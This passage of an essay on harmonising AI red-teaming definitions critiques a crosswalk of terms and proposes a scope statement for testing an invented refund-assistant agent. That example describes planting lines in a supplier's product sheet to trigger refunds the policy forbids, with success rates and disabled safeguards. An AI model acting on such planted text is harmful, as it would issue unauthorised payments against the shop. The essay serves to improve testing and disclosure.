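The list's entry for "red-team" did not change between editions. It describes a group that emulates an adversary's attack "against an enterprise's security posture", so the target is a company and not an AI product. Three days into the comment period, President Biden signed an order that defined red teaming of AI systems, but the list kept the older meaning. Neither edition defines an AI agent.

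The list had little force from the start. A summary of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023) notes that the council would not produce standards. The first edition also stated that it did not aim for complete harmonisation, because the two legal systems sometimes need different definitions.

The council then stopped meeting, so it is unclear who would issue a third edition. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, reported in March 2025 that there had been no meeting since April 2024. By May 2025 the French think tank Institut Montaigne was calling the council "effectively dormant", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Can Still Seek Export Control Cooperation With US Despite ‘Dormant’ TTC* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's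 *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (November 2024) had suggested that Congress consider whether results negotiated by the executive would last without a US law behind them.

The experts showed that a small group can agree on dozens of definitions and revise them within about a year. They had less success with the terms that legislators were also defining, and their work depended on a political forum that didn't last.

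### What a crosswalk can settle

A draft guideline on AI red teaming, posted in English and Korean on a GitHub account rather than a standards body's site, includes an ambitious crosswalk. It is labelled international but has no official standing. It cites annexes of ISO/IEC's unpublished draft on red teaming, so at least one contributor may have access to the working papers. Its notes describe a pipeline of collaborating agents, which suggests that AI wrote part of the guideline.

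The crosswalk maps 21 terms across seven frameworks, by its own count, although the table has 22 rows. It is a convenient index, but several of the supposed equivalents are wrong:

- It matches "agentic AI system" with NIST's "AI actor". In NIST's framework, AI actors are the people and organisations involved with an AI system.
- It matches "model-level testing" with "system testing" under the EU AI Act, which loses the distinction a buyer most needs.
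- It matches "AI red teaming" with the Act's "conformity assessment". That procedure checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, which red teaming alone can't establish.

The guideline also ranks five ISO standards and drafts for use in testing. When their definitions conflict, the one from the higher-ranked document applies. ISO/IEC's specification for testing AI ranks first and its 2022 AI vocabulary ranks last. A separate ranking of other sources puts law first, followed by contracts, international standards, national standards and industry guidance.

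These rankings determine which definition to use, but they don't resolve the disagreement. For example, ISO/IEC's testing specification and its draft amendment on generative AI define an AI model differently. The specification ranks higher, and under its wording the shop's stored returns policy might be part of the model. But the ranking is not a reason to count the policy as part of the model, and a vendor that follows the amendment will still use the term differently. The guideline's own glossary uses neither wording and defines a model by its weights, architecture and parameters.

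The same thing happens with "agent". The guideline ranks international standards above national ones, so ISO/IEC's definition, which counts a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, takes precedence over CAISI's. This ranking doesn't weaken CAISI's reason for requiring scaffolding, which is that new risks arise when a model's outputs control other software. But the guideline sensibly asks testers to record each conflict and explain their choice, and this record would be more useful to a reader than the ranking.

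A better crosswalk would show *how* two terms relate and give a case that separates them.

| First term | Second term | How the first relates to the second | A case that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI system", EU AI Act | "AI system", OECD | Almost the same | A system with no autonomy at all |
| "AI agent system", CAISI | "AI agent", ISO/IEC | Narrower | A robot vacuum cleaner with no generative model |
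| "Agentic AI", EDPS | "Agentic AI", CAISI | Narrower on the number of agents | The refund assistant working alone |
| "System" phase, OWASP | "System testing", ISO/IEC | Overlapping | The shop's written instructions |
| Red teaming, Japan AI Safety Institute | Red teaming, NIST's glossary | Overlapping | An employee who notices twenty refunds to one address |

The separating cases let readers check the table, but they also make it a lot of work to produce. Comparing ten bodies' definitions of one term in pairs takes 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 judgements, or 180 for the four terms "model", "system", "agent" and "red teaming". Comparing each definition with a central one takes only 40 judgements for all four terms, but it can miss differences between bodies, because two definitions can both be narrower than the central one and still differ from each other. Someone also has to write the central definitions,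 so a large crosswalk needs some of the same work as a shared vocabulary.

### A scope statement for the refund assistant

The list of questions in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* for before, during and after an exercise is a good starting point. The first questions cover which version of the model the team will evaluate, what safeguards are in place, which threat model the exercise probes and what counts as success. Later ones cover the testers' time, computing power, instructions and access, as well as who may read the results and who will fix the problems.

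The list dates from 2024 and suits a model or a chatbot better than an agent. Its questions cover automated tools that help the testers, but not the tools the target can use or the permissions it has. None of them covers how many attempts the testers made, and a reader can't interpret a success rate without that number.

A statement for configuration C could add these points. All the details below are invented.

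| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Refund assistant with one agent; staging copy with a dummy payment service |
| Version | Model release of 3 November; shop's instructions, version 14; no fallback model |
| Tools | Look up an order; read product sheets; issue a refund |
| Permissions | Refunds up to £50, to the original payment card only |
| Memory | Cleared after each chat |
| Safeguards | Output filter and refund limit on; staff approval off |
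| Attacker's access | Can edit one supplier's product sheet; can't see customers' chats |
| Attempts | 40 different planted lines, 25 attempts with each |
| Success criterion | The payment log shows a refund that the returns policy doesn't allow |
| Result | 50 of 1,000 attempts succeeded; 6 of the 40 lines worked at least once |
| Not tested | Typed attacks, customers' photos, staff approval, wrong answers to honest customers |

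A reader who has never heard of CAISI or the EDPS can tell from this what the testers attacked. The result includes both the share of attempts that succeeded (5%) and the share of planted lines that worked at least once (15%), so the vendor can't report only the more flattering figure.

The entry for staff approval is as important as the result, because the 5% result no longer applies to the shop's product if the shop switches approval on. The testers would then need to find out whether staff notice the bad requests. A new tool, a higher refund limit or a different model would also make the statement outdated. The shop could require the vendor to issue a new statement after any such change, even if only to report that nobody has repeated the test.

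One exercise may need several statements. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public exercise in 2024 whose targets were "models or applications" from four owners. Some generated video and others answered questions about documents, so a single success rate for the whole exercise would have meant very little.

A scope statement that lists disabled safeguards and successful attacks could help a real attacker. The vendor could give the buyer the full version under a confidentiality agreement and publish a shorter one. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* calls for organisers to justify anything they withhold, and the vendor could apply that rule to the shorter version.

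The other weakness is that vendors may not want to disclose this much. Most of the developers in Staufer and colleagues' index disclosed no internal safety results for their agents. A template won't change that unless large buyers or regulators ask vendors to complete it, but it would at least make it easy for them to write the request and notice when a vendor refuses.

### Who would maintain the terms

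Each shared term needs an organisation with the authority to correct it. ISO/IEC is the obvious candidate, because its members already vote on definitions and its unfinished document on red teaming will cover terminology. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative could contribute, since it plans to look for gaps in existing standards. OWASP could maintain the template for scope statements, because a template needs more frequent changes than a definition and OWASP produces documents much faster than ISO/IEC.

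ETRI, the Korean institute that proposed the red-teaming document, has also proposed a "Trustworthiness Fact Label" to ISO/IEC, according to Asia Business Daily. The label is meant to help consumers understand how far they can trust an AI product, and it could include a few lines from the scope statement. If it gave only a score, consumers still wouldn't know what was tested, which is also the problem with "we red-teamed it".

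Groups can also borrow definitions from one another. The Data Privacy Vocabularies and Controls Community Group's *AI Technology Concepts* takes AI terms from ISO/IEC's 2022 vocabulary. The group works under the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), but its vocabulary is not a W3C standard. Borrowing keeps definitions consistent only while both groups use the same edition. If ISO/IEC changes its entry for "agent", every group that copied the old one has to notice and decide whether to follow. Groups should therefore record the date and edition of the source for each term they borrow.

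A crosswalk between the definitions needs to be kept up to date. One finished in June 2026 would have needed three updates by the end of October. South Korea's science ministry published guidelines on AI security threats and on running AI red teams in July, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026). OWASP's new manual and the US agencies' new definition of an agent followed in October.

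Translation can also introduce errors. The Japan AI Safety Institute tells readers of its guide's English edition to consult the original text for accuracy. The guide's definition of red teaming covers both countermeasures and the people who respond to an attack. But the institute's Japanese web page summarises red teaming as a way for developers and providers to evaluate their countermeasures from an attacker's viewpoint. A translator who used only the summary would leave out those people, including the employee who notices the odd refunds. Translators should work from the full definition and test their version on the same borderline cases as the original drafters.

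Standards groups such as ISO/IEC cannot amend statutes, so only EU legislators can change the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. In the United States, states add their own definitions. A compilation held by the Oregon Legislature shows that Texas and Vermont define "algorithm" in identical words, as a computerised procedure made up of steps for carrying out a given task. Legislatures evidently reuse wording, so a good definition that is ready before a bill is drafted may have more influence than one that arrives afterwards.

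Once a law is in force, a standards body can only map its own terms to the legal ones. The shop and its vendor have more freedom, because their contract can specify that "agent" includes the refund assistant and that the red team must attack the refund tool. The contract can't change what the AI Act requires.

### Different purposes and a changing field

One possible objection to harmonising is that different purposes need different definitions, and the European Commission's practice supports it. The Commission's research centre developed an operational definition of AI for monitoring the field, and *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0* reviews that definition alongside the legal one in the proposed AI Act. A few doubtful cases matter less when a researcher is counting AI companies than when a company facing a fine needs to know whether the law applies to it.

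Kennedy and colleagues report a related criticism of red teaming, that popular lists of harms are too general to reflect the norms and values of a particular place. One aim of their 2024 exercise was therefore to find out how useful NIST's generative AI document was as a framework for testers.

The objection is a good reason not to force everyone to use the same boundaries, but a weaker reason for leaving the relations between terms unclear. A lawyer and a tester can disagree about whether B is an agent while agreeing that a model is part of a system, and that agreement is enough to stop either from treating a model test as a test of the product. Different purposes also can't justify every difference in definitions, since data-protection authorities with closely related tasks disagree about "agentic AI". A scope statement largely avoids the problem, because it describes the target without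 requiring anyone to change a definition.

A second objection is that agreeing on terms now would freeze them while the technology is still changing, but agreed terms can be revised. The EU-US experts rewrote more than a third of their definitions in the second edition, and the Japan AI Safety Institute revised its guide after six months and promised further changes. In support of the objection, the EU-US list describes standards as "difficult to change", and ISO/IEC's definition of an agent has outlasted the products its drafters knew. Revising terms also means that a report must cite the version it used.

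A definition based on what a system does can also outlast a change of components better than one that names a current technology. The second draft above would still work if another kind of model replaced language models, provided that the new model selected the actions. It would need revision if engineers could no longer tell where the model ended and the rest of the software began.

Waiting also causes problems, because vendors are already selling agents they describe as red-teamed, and buyers have to interpret those claims with the definitions they have. The scope statement is the easiest part to start now because mistakes in it are simple to correct. If the template lacks a row, for example, the next report can add one.
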